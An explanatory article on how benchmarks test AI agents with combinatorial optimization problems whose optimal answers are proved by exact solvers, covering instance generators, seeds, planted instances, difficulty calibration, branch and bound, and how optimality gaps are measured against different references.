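# Solver-verified combinatorial tasks as tests of AI agents

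## What a solver-verified task is

A solver-verified task is a test problem for an artificial intelligence (AI) system for which a conventional optimization program, called a solver, has already found the best possible answer and proved that it is the best. The problems come from scheduling, routing, packing and graph theory. One program generates new problems on demand, and the solver finds the best answer to each. The AI system then submits an answer, and a short checking program measures how far it falls short of the best one. No human judge takes part. Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConstraintBench*, a test built on ten kinds of business planning problem, that there are too many possibilities for a person to verify an answer by inspection, so without a solver there is nothing to compare it with.

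### Combinatorial optimization and a small example

Combinatorial optimization is the search for the best choice among a finite but usually enormous set of options, such as the order in which to visit customers or the assignment of nurses to shifts. Its uses include logistics, production planning and bioinformatics (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2025, *CO-Bench*). Each problem has an objective, which is the number to minimize or maximize, such as the length of a delivery route, and constraints, which are the rules an answer has to obey. An answer that satisfies every constraint is feasible. An instance is one problem with all its numbers filled in, like the following one.

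A van starts at a depot D, at the corner (0,0) of a street grid. It has to visit four stops once each, A at (0,3), B at (4,3), C at (4,0) and E at (2,1), and then return to D. The van keeps to the streets, so the distance between two points is the number of blocks east or west plus the number of blocks north or south. The distance from A to E, for example, is 2 + 2 = 4 blocks. The van can visit the four stops in 24 orders. A tour driven backwards has the same length, so there are 12 distinct tours.

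| Length in blocks | Tours |
|---|---|
| 16 | D-A-B-C-E-D |
| 18 | D-A-B-E-C-D, D-A-E-B-C-D, D-C-B-A-E-D |
| 20 | D-A-C-B-E-D, D-A-E-C-B-D |
| 22 | D-B-A-E-C-D, D-C-A-B-E-D |
| 24 | D-A-C-E-B-D, D-B-A-C-E-D, D-B-C-A-E-D |
| 26 | D-B-E-A-C-D |

The best tour is D-A-B-C-E-D, which takes 3 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 16 blocks. Suppose an AI system instead returns D-A-E-C-B-D, which takes 3 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 7 = 20. The sensible rule of always driving to the nearest unvisited stop can produce this answer. O'Reilly's *Revisiting a Traveling Salesman* observes that many people propose this rule when they first hear of the problem. Stops A and E are both 3 blocks from D, and the van goes to A. Stops B and E are both 4 blocks from A, and the van goes to E. It then visits C and B, which leaves it 7 blocks from D. If either tie were broken the other way, the same rule would find the 16-block tour.

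### Why checking is easier than finding

To check the tour of 20 blocks, a program confirms that each stop appears once and adds five distances. For a tour of 20 stops, it adds 21. Finding the best tour gets harder much faster as stops are added. *In pursuit of the traveling salesman* (Cook, 2017) describes a 1962 contest in which Procter & Gamble offered $10,000 for the shortest route through a set of American cities. A mathematician could in principle have found it by trying every route, but the number of routes grows too quickly for this to be practical. Ten stops allow 1,814,400 distinct tours. Twenty allow about 1.2 × 10^18, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need more than 38 years.

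A problem can have a long list of candidates and still be easy. A road map also contains an astronomical number of paths between two towns, but a standard algorithm finds the shortest without listing them. For the delivery tour, which mathematicians call the traveling salesman problem, nobody has a method that is fast on every instance. A method counts as fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question.

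That question is still open. Many researchers also assumed that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle into which other hard problems can be translated, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted this exponential-time hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Fortnow expects no practical benefit, and his follow-up post, Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the search technique that practical logic solvers already use. Large instances therefore stay hard in practice, but it would be wrong to write that NP-hard problems are known to require exponential time.

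Adding up the legs of a tour can prove that it is 20 blocks long, but not that no shorter tour exists. Ruling out every shorter tour takes an exact solver, which is software that can find a best solution and prove that none is better, given enough time. Tso and colleagues use Gurobi, a commercial exact solver. When Gurobi reports a solution as optimal, it has proved that no feasible solution has a better objective value.

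### Agents, and questions that leak

The systems under test are built on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce more of it. Sun and colleagues define an agent as a language model inside a structured workflow of repeated interactions with the outside world. The model reasons about what to try, acts (usually by running code), reads the result, and reasons again with a record of the earlier steps. Sun and colleagues give their agents a Linux machine and 64 rounds of writing and testing. Tso and colleagues test the model alone, allowing one reply with no solver and no feedback, so a routing score from one set-up is a poor guide to performance in the other.

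Questions from both kinds of test can leak into training text, which includes much of the public web, so a set posted online can end up there with its answers. If a web page gave D-A-B-C-E-D as the best tour for the five points above, a model could repeat it without comparing any tours, and its score would reveal little about how it would handle a new set of deliveries. This is called contamination, where a model scores higher because it saw the test material, or near copies of it, in training. *NPHardEval* (Fan, Hua and colleagues, 2023) argues that public, unchanging benchmarks encourage overfitting, though it does not measure how far this had inflated existing scores. Fixed sets also become too easy as models improve. *Nondeterministic Polynomial-Time Problem Challenge*, a later benchmark with 25 problem types, was motivated by the concern that models can master a new test in less than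 a year. A program that generates instances can help with both problems by supplying new numbers every time and larger instances once the small ones become too easy.

### From seed to score

That program, called the generator, produces instances from settings and a seed, which is the number that starts a random number generator. For the delivery example, the settings might be "four stops, coordinates up to (4,3)" and the seed might be 7. The generator would use them to draw the positions of A, B, C and E. Another laboratory can rebuild the test exactly by running the same code with the same settings and seed. Changing the seed normally produces a different instance. Some generators also supply a story. In *ConstraintBench*, the seed selects an industry, a company size, a level of urgency, a region and a specialization, and a language model then writes a planning scenario based on them.

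Next, the exact solver returns D-A-B-C-E-D and a proof that no solution beats 16, which becomes the reference value for judging the agent's answer. On a large instance, the solver may run out of time before it completes the proof. Tso and colleagues discard such tasks. Where no optimum is available, Sun and colleagues use the best reported value, which keeps harder problems in the test but means the reference value may not be optimal.

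The agent receives the instance, usually as a written description with instructions on the answer format, but never sees the reference. Suppose it returns the tour D-A-E-C-B-D. It might also state that the tour is 16 blocks long. The checker is the program that tests feasibility and recomputes the objective from the submitted decisions, so it does not use any length the agent reports. It confirms that the tour starts and ends at D and visits each stop once, then calculates a length of 20 blocks. A scoring rule converts this into a result, commonly the optimality gap, which is how much worse the answer is than the optimum as a fraction of the optimum. Here the gap is (20 − 16)/16, or 25%.

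Feasibility has to be checked before length. If the agent dropped stop E, its tour D-A-B-C-D would measure 14 blocks, two fewer than the proved optimum, but one customer would get no parcel. The grader consists of the checker, the scoring rule and the computing environment they run in.

### A solution, a formulation or an algorithm

The same delivery problem can support three rather different tests, depending on what the agent has to hand in.

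In the simplest kind of task, the agent has to solve one instance. In the walk-through above, for example, it gives an order of stops and the checker evaluates it. *ConstraintBench* works this way, and describes itself as a test of reasoning about constraints and searching through combinations.

The agent may instead be asked for a formulation, which means translating the description into mathematics and leaving the search to a solver. The delivery tour is usually formulated as an integer linear program (ILP), which has a linear objective, linear constraints and variables that must be whole numbers. It needs 20 variables, one for each ordered pair of points. Each variable is 1 if the van drives directly from the first point to the second and 0 if it does not. The objective is the total distance driven, and the constraints require the van to enter and leave every point once.

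Those constraints are not enough, because they also allow two separate loops, D-A-E-D and B-C-B. Together the loops enter and leave every point once, but no single van can drive them as one tour. A correct formulation needs further constraints that forbid a closed loop through only some of the points. A test could easily miss the omission on this instance, because the loops measure 10 and 6 blocks, and their total of 16 is also the optimal value of the correct formulation. Tso and colleagues describe comparing objective values as the common pattern in earlier formulation benchmarks, whereas their own checker goes through the constraints one by one.

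A designer can also ask for a reusable algorithm, a program that must work on instances the agent has never seen. In *CO-Bench*, the agent develops its program on one set of instances, and the grader runs it on a hidden set with ten seconds of computing time per instance. The benchmark has 36 problems and 6,482 test instances. The nearest-stop rule may find the 16-block tour in the example above through a lucky tie-break, but such luck matters much less when the score depends on the whole collection.

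In practice, a task may not clearly separate formulation from search. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) has language models write solver programs for 100 problems, runs them on 4,577 instances and checks only the solutions they produce. Such a program may pass a formulation to an existing solver or carry out its own search. The study compares how well models do with different representations. An agent with a code interpreter that is asked only to find a tour can write the ILP, call a solver and copy out the result. The task then tests formulation rather than search, so a score means little without a list of the agent's tools.

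### From instance libraries to agent benchmarks

Operations research, the discipline that applies mathematics to planning decisions, has shared test instances for more than thirty years. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (2026) names three standard libraries: TSPLIB, MIPLIB and OR-Library. They supply instances as data files or mathematics, so nobody has to interpret a written business problem first. Researchers built the libraries to compare solvers, and public access to the instances and best known results helps with that. MIPLIB's change log, for example, records new best known values for existing instances. But public access is a problem when testing language models, and it affects *CO-Bench*, which takes most of its problems from OR-Library.

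*NPHardEval* was an early attempt to give language models fresh instances instead. It has nine problems, which Fan and colleagues sort by complexity class, that is, by how the effort of solving them grows with their size:

- In class P, where fast methods exist, are searching a sorted list, counting the edits that turn one string into another, and finding a shortest path.
- Under NP-complete they place the knapsack problem and two yes-or-no questions: whether a tour within a given length exists, and whether a given number of colors suffices to color a graph so that no two connected points match.
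- Under NP-hard they place the shortest tour, the coloring with the fewest colors, and the scheduling of meetings.

Hugging Face's *NPHardEval Leaderboard* describes 900 questions, 100 for each problem, spread over ten levels of difficulty. In the yes-or-no coloring problem, level 1 has 6 points and 6 connections, and level 10 has 15 points and 24 connections. Complexity classes describe what happens as problems grow large, but a conventional program solves a 15-point graph immediately, so the labels are a weaker guide to difficulty here than they appear to be. The knapsack problem also doesn't fit its label well, because the formal task is to find the most valuable load, which is an optimization problem rather than a yes-or-no question.

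The developers of NPHardEval planned to replace its questions every month. As of November 2025, the release log in the project's code repository, casmlab's *NPHardEval*, listed only the original data of 24 December 2023 and a complete replacement on 26 January 2024. The developers had also withheld the generator's code to prevent people from gaming the benchmark, so outsiders could not easily continue the updates.

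Later tests moved from posing questions toward assigning work. In 2025, *CO-Bench* had agents write and refine algorithms. In July 2026, *Opti-Agent-Bench* gave agents business problems to carry from description to result. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added 31 instances from paid industrial projects in October, in which the agent has to question a simulated client to get facts missing from the brief. The reference for each instance is the solution that a human expert delivered and the client accepted. It has not been proven optimal, so an agent could beat it. In November, *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) described agents that write their own solvers for hard factory-scheduling problems, and proposed a standardized benchmark to compare models on this task.

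## Generating instances from seeds

Researchers were sharing large test problems as seeds long before there were language models to test. Taillard's short article *Benchmarks for basic scheduling problems* (1993) proposed 260 factory-scheduling instances. The largest have 500 jobs and 20 machines, and so 10,000 processing times each, but the article lists each one in a single line of three numbers: a seed, the length of the best schedule Taillard had found, and a lower bound, a length no schedule can beat. The article also gives the random number generator and the order in which to use its output, so a reader can rebuild all 10,000 times from the seed.

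### Rebuilding an instance

Taillard's random number generator turns one whole number, X, into the next by a fixed rule:

next X = (16807 × X) mod (2^31 − 1)

Here "mod" means the remainder after division. Dividing the new X by 2^31 − 1 gives a fraction between 0 and 1, which the program scales to the range it needs. In the flow-shop instances, where every job visits the machines in the same order, processing times range from 1 to 99. The first published seed is 873654221. Applying the rule once gives 1160797808, which yields a fraction of about 0.54 and a processing time of 54. Applying it again yields a processing time of 83.

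So job 1 takes 54 units of time on machine 1. The 83 goes to job 2, because the flow-shop procedure fills in every job on one machine before it moves to the next machine. The job-shop procedure in the same article fills in every operation of one job before it moves to the next job. It also needs a second seed to set the order in which each job visits the machines. Someone who confused the two loops would generate the right numbers from the right seed but put them in the wrong places. Comparing the instance's lower bound with the published one reveals most such mistakes. The bound for the first instance should be 1232.

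The delivery example can use the same rule:

```
make_instance(seed, max_x = 4, max_y = 3):
    X = seed
    used = {(0,0)}                        # the depot D
    for each stop in A, B, C, E:
        repeat
            x = draw(0, max_x)
            y = draw(0, max_y)
        until (x,y) is not in used
        place the stop at (x,y) and add it to used
    return the stops

draw(low, high):
    X = (16807 * X) mod 2147483647
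    return low + floor((high - low + 1) * X / 2147483647)
```

Seed 7 puts the stops at A (0,3), B (1,0), C (3,2) and E (1,3). If the programmer drew y before x, the same seed would give A (4,0), B (1,1), C (2,2) and E (3,1). Neither map matches the one in the earlier walk-through, which would need a different seed or rule. The shortest tour is 12 blocks on both maps, so comparing the optimal lengths would not reveal the mistake. Such coincidences are much rarer when schedules are more than a thousand units long, but comparing the finished files is safer.

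### What the seed leaves open

Taillard defines an instance by its seed and the procedure for generating it, and the procedure can easily change. Many generators call a software library for their random numbers, and an update to the library can change the numbers that a seed produces. A program restricted to 32-bit integers also has to scale the fraction with a slightly different formula, which occasionally rounds to a different whole number. Taillard picked instances for which the two formulas always agree. A benchmark developer can record the library version or put the generator's few lines of arithmetic into the benchmark's own code.

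The seed also doesn't control the solver that supplies the reference value. Solving times vary with the hardware and with random choices inside the solver, as Singla, Pareek and colleagues (2026) note in *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback*. If the solver completes its proof, the optimal value is the same on every machine, although the solution may differ when several are equally good. Time limits are more of a problem because Tso and colleagues discard tasks for which Gurobi cannot prove a solution optimal in time, and a slower computer would run out of time more often. The same seed could then produce a different, probably easier test.

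Scores also depend on the model's own randomness. A language model normally picks each word by chance from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Tso and colleagues set it to 0, which should always select the most likely word, and got identical outputs when they reran 20 tasks. They ran each task only once for the main results, so they could not estimate how much scores vary between runs. *Nondeterministic Polynomial-Time Problem Challenge* (NPPC) uses a temperature above 0 because reasoning models perform better that way. It averages scores over three seeds, with 30 instances per seed at each difficulty level.

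Even if a model always gives the same answer to the same instance, its score will vary from one draw of instances to another. If it can solve half of all instances of some kind, its score on 90 of them has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. *ConstraintBench* has 20 instances of each kind of problem, which raises the standard deviation to 11 points. Small differences between models on a single kind of problem are therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

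### When a language model writes the scenario

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates 44 kinds of task, from sums to Sudoku, using conventional code alone, so the same settings and seed give the same puzzle. But the settings can depend on the model being tested. Before posing a puzzle, the program estimates how much text the solution requires. If this exceeds 85% of the model's output limit, the program cuts the puzzle's size by a fifth, repeating this until the solution fits. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks, n disks take 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. Two models with different output limits can therefore receive different puzzles from the same starting settings, and a fair comparison must take the final settings into account.

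In *ConstraintBench*, the seed determines much less. For each kind of planning problem, Tso and colleagues list about 45 industries and five options for each of the scenario's other four features, which makes about 28,000 combinations. The program numbers the combinations and uses seed 42 to pick some without repeats. One describes a mid-size US electronics retailer that fulfills online orders during a seasonal peak and holds little stock. The combination doesn't specify any orders, prices or capacities.

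A language-model agent generates each instance from a seed. It can run Python code, check the structure of its draft, save its work and use the Gurobi solver to test whether a feasible solution exists. If none does, Gurobi identifies a minimal set of conflicting constraints, and the agent revises the draft. The agent has up to nine attempts.

Running the pipeline again with seed 42 would select the same retailer, but the agent could give it different orders and prices. Once the provider retired the model, nobody could repeat that step. To reproduce the published scores, a laboratory needs the 200 saved tasks, which can leak into training data like any other fixed set. Using an agent gives Tso and colleagues variety that would be tedious to program by hand. In one of their tasks, two parts depots cannot both operate because of a dispute over union jurisdiction.

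### Instances built backwards from the answer

A generator can also choose the answer first and build a problem around it. Such an instance is called planted. Ren, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A2utoLPBench*, plant linear programs, which resemble ILPs but allow fractional quantities. The problems have the form

maximize c·x, subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0.

For a factory, x lists the quantities to make and c the profit per unit. Each row of A gives the amounts of one resource that the products use, and b gives the supplies. The generator works in this order:

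1. Draw the planted solution x, with each entry a whole number from 1 to 5.
2. Draw the entries of A from the same range.
3. Draw a positive weight for each resource, between 0.5 and 3, and call the list of weights λ.
4. Set b = Ax, so that the planted solution uses up every resource.
5. Set c = Aᵀλ, so that the profit on each product is the weighted sum of the resources it uses.

The optimal value is then c·x, and the proof takes one line. For any feasible plan y,

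c·y = λ·(Ay) ≤ λ·b = λ·(Ax) = c·x.

The inequality holds because the weights are positive and y uses no more of any resource than is available. Ren and colleagues reach the same result through the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which a solution of a linear program satisfies exactly when it is optimal, so they call the method inverse-KKT.

Take a bakery that makes loaves and cakes, with a planted solution of 2 loaves and 3 cakes. A loaf uses 1 unit of flour and 3 of oven time, and a cake uses 2 of flour and 1 of oven time. The supplies must be 2 + 6 = 8 units of flour and 6 + 3 = 9 of oven time. With weights of 1 for flour and 2 for oven time, a loaf earns 1 + 6 = 7 and a cake earns 2 + 2 = 4. The agent has to solve this problem:

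maximize 7x₁ + 4x₂, subject to x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 8, 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 9 and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

The planted solution earns 14 + 12 = 26. Adding the flour constraint to twice the oven constraint gives 7x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 26, so no plan earns more.

A language model then turns the numbers into a word problem, and a program confirms that every number appears in the text. The seed reproduces the mathematics but not necessarily the wording, which can greatly affect how many problems a model solves. On problems with 40 variables and 40 constraints, MiMo-V2.5 solved 91.7% when it had written the texts itself and none when DeepSeek-V4 had written them. Ren and colleagues suggest that layout is part of the reason, because large problems are harder to parse when each supply appears next to its row of numbers instead of in a list at the end.

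Planting does leave clues. The bakery's planted solution uses up both resources, so x₁ + 2x₂ is exactly 8 and 3x₁ + x₂ is exactly 9. Those equations have only one solution, 2 loaves and 3 cakes, which an agent can find without using the profits. The shortcut works at every size in the published set, because there are always at least as many constraints as variables and the generator avoids matrices that would give the equations several solutions. It saves an agent with a solver almost no work. The more serious problem is that an agent could misread every "at most" as "exactly" and still get full marks, although it would fail on an ordinary business problem where some resources are left over.

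The remedy is to add constraints with spare supply and give them a weight of zero. For example, a limit of 7 baked goods in total leaves the optimum at 26, but the three equations now have no common solution.

The same construction also produces an ILP with a known optimum, since the planted quantities are whole numbers, but the ILP would be easy to solve. The proof also covers fractional plans, so most solvers, which start by ignoring the whole-number requirement, would immediately get a bound of 26, which equals the value of the best whole-number plan.

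A logic puzzle can contain statistical clues to its hidden solution. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses, each of which gives a value, true or false, for three variables. An assignment satisfies a clause if it matches at least one of those values. Suppose a generator picks a secret assignment and keeps only the random clauses that the assignment satisfies. Any three variables allow eight possible clauses, and the secret assignment rules out the one in which all three values are wrong. Of the seven that remain, four give the secret value for any one of the variables and three give the opposite. With enough clauses, taking the more common value for each variable reveals the assignment.

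Tuning an instance after solving it can also reveal information about the solution. Tso and colleagues are developing a step that sets budgets at, for example, 1.15 times the optimal cost, so that only good plans are feasible. An agent that knew the rule could divide the budget by 1.15 to get the optimal cost, though it would still have to find the plan.

### Controlling difficulty

The obvious way to make an instance harder is to make it bigger, but size is a poor guide. Taillard found schedules that matched the lower bound, and were therefore optimal, for 97 of 100 job-shop instances with 100 jobs and 20 machines. With 15 jobs and 15 machines, about a ninth as many operations, the count was 0 out of 50. When there are many more jobs than machines, the busiest machine's total workload largely determines the length of the schedule, and a good schedule can keep that machine running almost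 without a break. (Part of the difference is that the bound itself is weak on the smaller instances.)

For flow shops with 20 jobs and 5 machines, Taillard therefore generated 100 instances, solved each one roughly with a search heuristic and kept the ten that looked hardest. An instance looked hard if the best schedule found was far from the bound and repeated searches gave different results. Taillard called the choice very subjective. Because of this selection, the published seeds are not a random sample, and results on them may not carry over to new seeds.

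Taillard's instances also differ from a real factory because he drew every processing time independently, so a job that takes 99 units on one machine is no more likely than any other to be slow on the next. *Structured versus Random Benchmarks for the Permutation Flow-Shop Scheduling Problem*, the web page for a 2002 journal article, provides a generator with documented settings for more structured instances.

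### Where the hard instances are

NP-hardness doesn't show that a typical instance is hard either, because it describes the worst case. Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor (1991), in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, pointed out that many typical instances are easy and tried to locate the hard ones. One of their test problems was the Hamilton circuit, a round trip that visits every point of a network once and uses only existing connections. They generated random networks with different numbers of connections and counted the steps a search program took.

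In sparse networks a circuit almost never exists, and the program soon runs into dead ends. Dense networks have so many circuits that it quickly finds one. For networks with N points, the chance that a circuit exists jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 when the average number of connections per point is around ln N + ln ln N, which is about 6 for 100 points. The search was slowest around this jump, where networks contain many routes that nearly work and have little in common. The program goes far along a wrong route before it reaches a dead end, and then has to undo many steps. Cheeseman and colleagues compared the jump to a phase transition, like water freezing, and found similar transitions in graph coloring and logic puzzles.

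Their coloring experiments also show that judging difficulty by eye is unreliable. Before searching, they simplified each graph with a few rules, such as removing any point with fewer neighbors than there are colors, since a color will always be left for it. They had carefully built some graphs by hand to be hard, and these rules reduced all of them to trivial cases.

The delivery problem has no such jump, since a tour always exists. For this problem, Cheeseman and colleagues kept the average distance fixed and varied how much the distances differed. The amount of search needed changed sharply with this spread, and the change was sharper with more stops. A generator that controls only the number of stops therefore leaves out a setting that can affect difficulty just as much.

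*Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) showed that many random logic formulas are surprisingly easy to solve, but that the right distribution and parameters produce hard ones. In random 3-SAT, difficulty peaks near 4.3 clauses per variable, around the transition from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable formulas. This peak describes typical formulas, and individual ones can be much easier or harder. *The satisfiability constraint gap* (Gent and Walsh, 1996) found that difficulty varies enormously among loosely constrained formulas and that some are far harder than those at the transition, so a designer who wants every instance to be hard still has to measure each one.

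### Levels set by models and rewards set by solvers

NPPC measures difficulty by how often language models fail. It argues that no single formula could work for all 25 of its problems, because a graph, a logic formula and a list of numbers become hard in different ways. The settings for each problem's ten levels are chosen by hand and then calibrated against models' results, with success above 90% at level 1 and below 10% at level 10. The models include DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both from early 2025, so level 10 indicates what was hard for models of that time. The program can generate harder levels when newer models pass level 10.

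The scale can also reflect difficulties that have little to do with search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still solved more than half of the level 10 instances of one problem, where the task is to find a short string that contains every string in a list. The prompts were more than 50,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the developers attribute this result to the model's ability to handle long texts.

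The 2026 study by Singla and colleagues uses the solver's effort instead. They trained two language models to write mixed-integer programs and rewarded them when the exact solver SCIP had to work hard. An exact solver splits a problem into smaller subproblems, called nodes, until it has ruled out every better solution, so the number of nodes measures its work. An invalid or infeasible instance earns nothing. For a valid one, the reward is

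0.70 × hardness + 0.15 × closeness to the requested size + 0.15 × diversity.

Three quarters of the hardness score comes from log N / log 5000, capped at 1, where N is the number of nodes SCIP explores. On this part, an instance solved at the first node scores 0, one that takes 71 nodes scores about half, and one that takes 5,000 or more scores 1. The remaining quarter depends on the gap between the solver's bound and the optimum before branching begins. A size term stops a model from earning reward by writing ever larger instances. Other checks reject badly scaled numbers and clumsy formulations, which slow a solver down without making the underlying decision harder.

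Training the larger model raised the median number of nodes by a factor of 1.7 to 5.0 on problems about which warehouses to open. The factor was 1.9 to 4.5 on max-cut, where the task is to divide a graph's points into two groups with as many connections between them as possible. The ranking of the models also held under HiGHS and Gurobi, two solvers not used in training, so the instances' difficulty is not just due to a weakness in SCIP.

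How hard an instance is for a solver does not determine how hard it is for an agent. A solver takes a fraction of a second on the 40-by-40 linear programs of Ren and colleagues, but DeepSeek-V4 solved only 8.3% of them when MiMo-V2.5 worded the problems, compared with about 95% at the next smaller size. The model had to copy 1,600 coefficients from the text into a program before any solver could start. A benchmark built to maximize solver effort could miss this kind of failure.

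### NP-hardness after October 2026

Several benchmark papers cite NP-hardness or NP-completeness as a reason to expect their problems to stay difficult. They can no longer cite the exponential-time hypothesis as evidence that those problems need exponential time, because it was refuted in October 2026. OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time that grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), as Aaronson reported in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026). Anthropic published a second refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), on October 27. OpenAI's running time still grows faster than any fixed power of n, so the result leaves P versus NP open.

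OpenAI's algorithm makes no difference at the sizes benchmarks use. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, and no computer could store such an input.

NP-hardness was already weak evidence that the tasks are difficult. NPPC describes its problems as computationally intractable even with specialized tools, but solvers handle many instances of practical size. In *BeyondBench*, the suite labeled NP-complete includes logic formulas with at most eight variables, and so at most 256 possible assignments. It also includes finding the order of multiplying a chain of matrices that takes the fewest operations, a problem that Srivastava and colleagues check with a standard fast algorithm. The time an ordinary solver took on the actual instances would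 be better evidence of difficulty than the complexity class.

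## Establishing the best possible answer

The solver normally doesn't show its proof that no delivery tour is shorter than 16 blocks, but for five points the proof is short enough to write out.

### A proof by hand

Give D the value 1, A 2, B 2, C 1 and E 2. The distance between any two points is then at least the sum of their values:

| Pair | DA | DB | DC | DE | AB | AC | AE | BC | BE | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
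| Distance | 3 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Sum of values | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The length of any tour is the sum of five distances, which is at least the sum of the values at both ends of each leg. The van arrives at every point once and leaves it once, so this sum of values counts each value twice. Therefore, no tour can be shorter than 2 × (1 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 2) = 16 blocks, and D-A-B-C-E-D is exactly that long.

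The proof covers all 12 tours without listing any of them. For a van with 20 stops, the same argument would take 21 values and 210 comparisons, whereas there are about 10^18 tours.

The values come from the tour. For the proof to reach 16, the values at the two ends of each leg the van drives must add up to exactly that leg's distance, so D + A = 3, A + B = 4, B + C = 3, C + E = 3 and E + D = 3. These equations have only one solution, which leaves only the five distances that the tour doesn't use to check. The values play the same role as the weights on flour and oven time in the bakery proof. On many maps, though, no set of values reaches the length of the best tour, and a solver needs further steps to close the gap.

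### The tour as an integer program

With d_ij for the distance from point i to point j, and x_ij for the variable that is 1 if the van drives that leg, the ILP for the tour is:

```
minimize    the sum of d_ij * x_ij over all ordered pairs
subject to  for each point i:  sum over j of x_ij = 1    (leave once)
            for each point j:  sum over i of x_ij = 1    (arrive once)
            for each group S of two or more points, but not all:
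                sum of x_ij, with i in S and j outside S, >= 1
            every x_ij is 0 or 1
```

The constraints on groups forbid separate loops, since no leg leads out of a closed loop. Five points need only ten of these constraints, one for each pair, because if five points split into separate loops, one loop must have only two points. With 21 points, there are about a million, so solvers usually start without these constraints and add one whenever a candidate answer breaks it.

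Leaving out some of a problem's requirements gives a relaxation of it. This can only add candidates, so the relaxation's best value is a bound on the original problem's best value. Solvers usually drop the whole-number requirement too, letting each x_ij take any value from 0 to 1, because the result is a linear program, which they can solve quickly.

The hand proof also holds for this relaxation, since it uses only the arrivals and departures at each point. The relaxation's best value is therefore 16, the same as the best tour's, so the solver has almost nothing left to search. This is also why the faulty formulation described earlier gave the right number despite having no constraints against loops.

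### Branch and bound, and cutting planes

Most instances take more work, as a small change to the bakery illustrates. Profits stay at 7 per loaf and 4 per cake, but oven time falls from 9 units to 8, and the bakery now sells only whole loaves and cakes:

maximize 7x₁ + 4x₂, subject to x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 8, 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 8, and x₁, x₂ whole numbers of at least 0.

If fractions are allowed, the best plan is 1.6 loaves and 3.2 cakes, worth 24. Branch and bound picks a variable with a fractional value, here the number of loaves, and splits the problem into one with at most 1 loaf and one with at least 2. Every whole-number plan fits one of these two problems, so the split excludes none of them.

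| Subproblem | Best plan with fractions | Value | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plans | 1.6 loaves, 3.2 cakes | 24 | Split on loaves |
| At least 2 loaves | 2 loaves, 2 cakes | 22 | Keep as the incumbent |
| At most 1 loaf | 1 loaf, 3.5 cakes | 21 | Discard |

The incumbent is the best feasible solution the solver has found so far, here a plan worth 22. Plans with at most 1 loaf are worth no more than 21, so the solver can discard that branch without checking any of its whole-number plans. The upper bound starts at 24 and falls as the solver works through the branches. When it reaches 22, the solver has proved that the incumbent is optimal.

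A cutting plane is an extra constraint that every whole-number plan satisfies and the current fractional plan violates. Adding twice the flour constraint to the oven constraint gives 5x₁ + 5x₂ ≤ 24, or x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4.8. The bakery makes a whole number of goods, so x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4. This excludes the plan with 1.6 loaves and 3.2 cakes. The best plan is now 2 loaves and 2 cakes even when fractions are allowed, so the solver doesn't have to branch. Gurobi combines branching with cuts, and simplifies the problem beforehand in a step called presolve.

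### What a score means against different references

A solver that runs out of time still has an incumbent and a bound, but some benchmarks have only a best known value with no bound, so the same score means something different in each case.

The optimality gap is exact when it is measured against a proved optimum. If the shortest possible tour is proved to be 16 blocks, a 20-block tour is 25% too long. The drawback of keeping only tasks with proved optima, as Tso and colleagues do, is that *ConstraintBench* contains no instance that Gurobi could not solve to proved optimality within the time limit.

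An incumbent with a bound gives a range. Suppose someone has found the 16-block tour and knows only that no two points are less than 3 blocks apart. Five legs then take at least 15 blocks, so the tour is at most 1 block too long. (One more observation finishes this proof, because a round trip on a grid always has an even length.)

*FrontierOR* (2026) has 180 algorithm-design tasks taken from operations research papers, with five large instances each. It gave Gurobi one processor core and one hour per instance. For 471 of the 900 instances, the reference is an incumbent, the best solution found but not proven optimal. The median gap between incumbent and bound, where available, was 24.3%.

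Gurobi reports the gap between the incumbent and the bound as a fraction of the incumbent. On a minimization problem with an incumbent of 100, a gap of 24.3% puts the bound at 75.7, so the optimum could be anywhere from 75.7 to 100. An agent that also reaches 100 has matched the reference, but its solution could be anywhere from 0 to about 32% (24.3/75.7) above the optimum.

A wide gap can come from a weak bound even when the incumbent is good. To get a second reference, *FrontierOR* reimplemented the specialized algorithms from all 180 source papers. Claude Opus 4.6 matched Gurobi to within 1%, or beat it, on 44% of the large instances, but did so against the specialized algorithms on only 39%. On the 50 hardest tasks, its share fell from 36% to 26%. The strongest model, Claude Fable 5, dropped only from 60% to 58% on the full set. Gurobi's incumbents were therefore sometimes well short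 of the best available solutions, mostly on the hardest tasks, which *FrontierOR* selected partly because Gurobi often ran out of time on them.

The specialized algorithms are not always a better reference either. They failed to come within 1% of Gurobi's result on 21% of the instances. A designer could run both and keep the better value.

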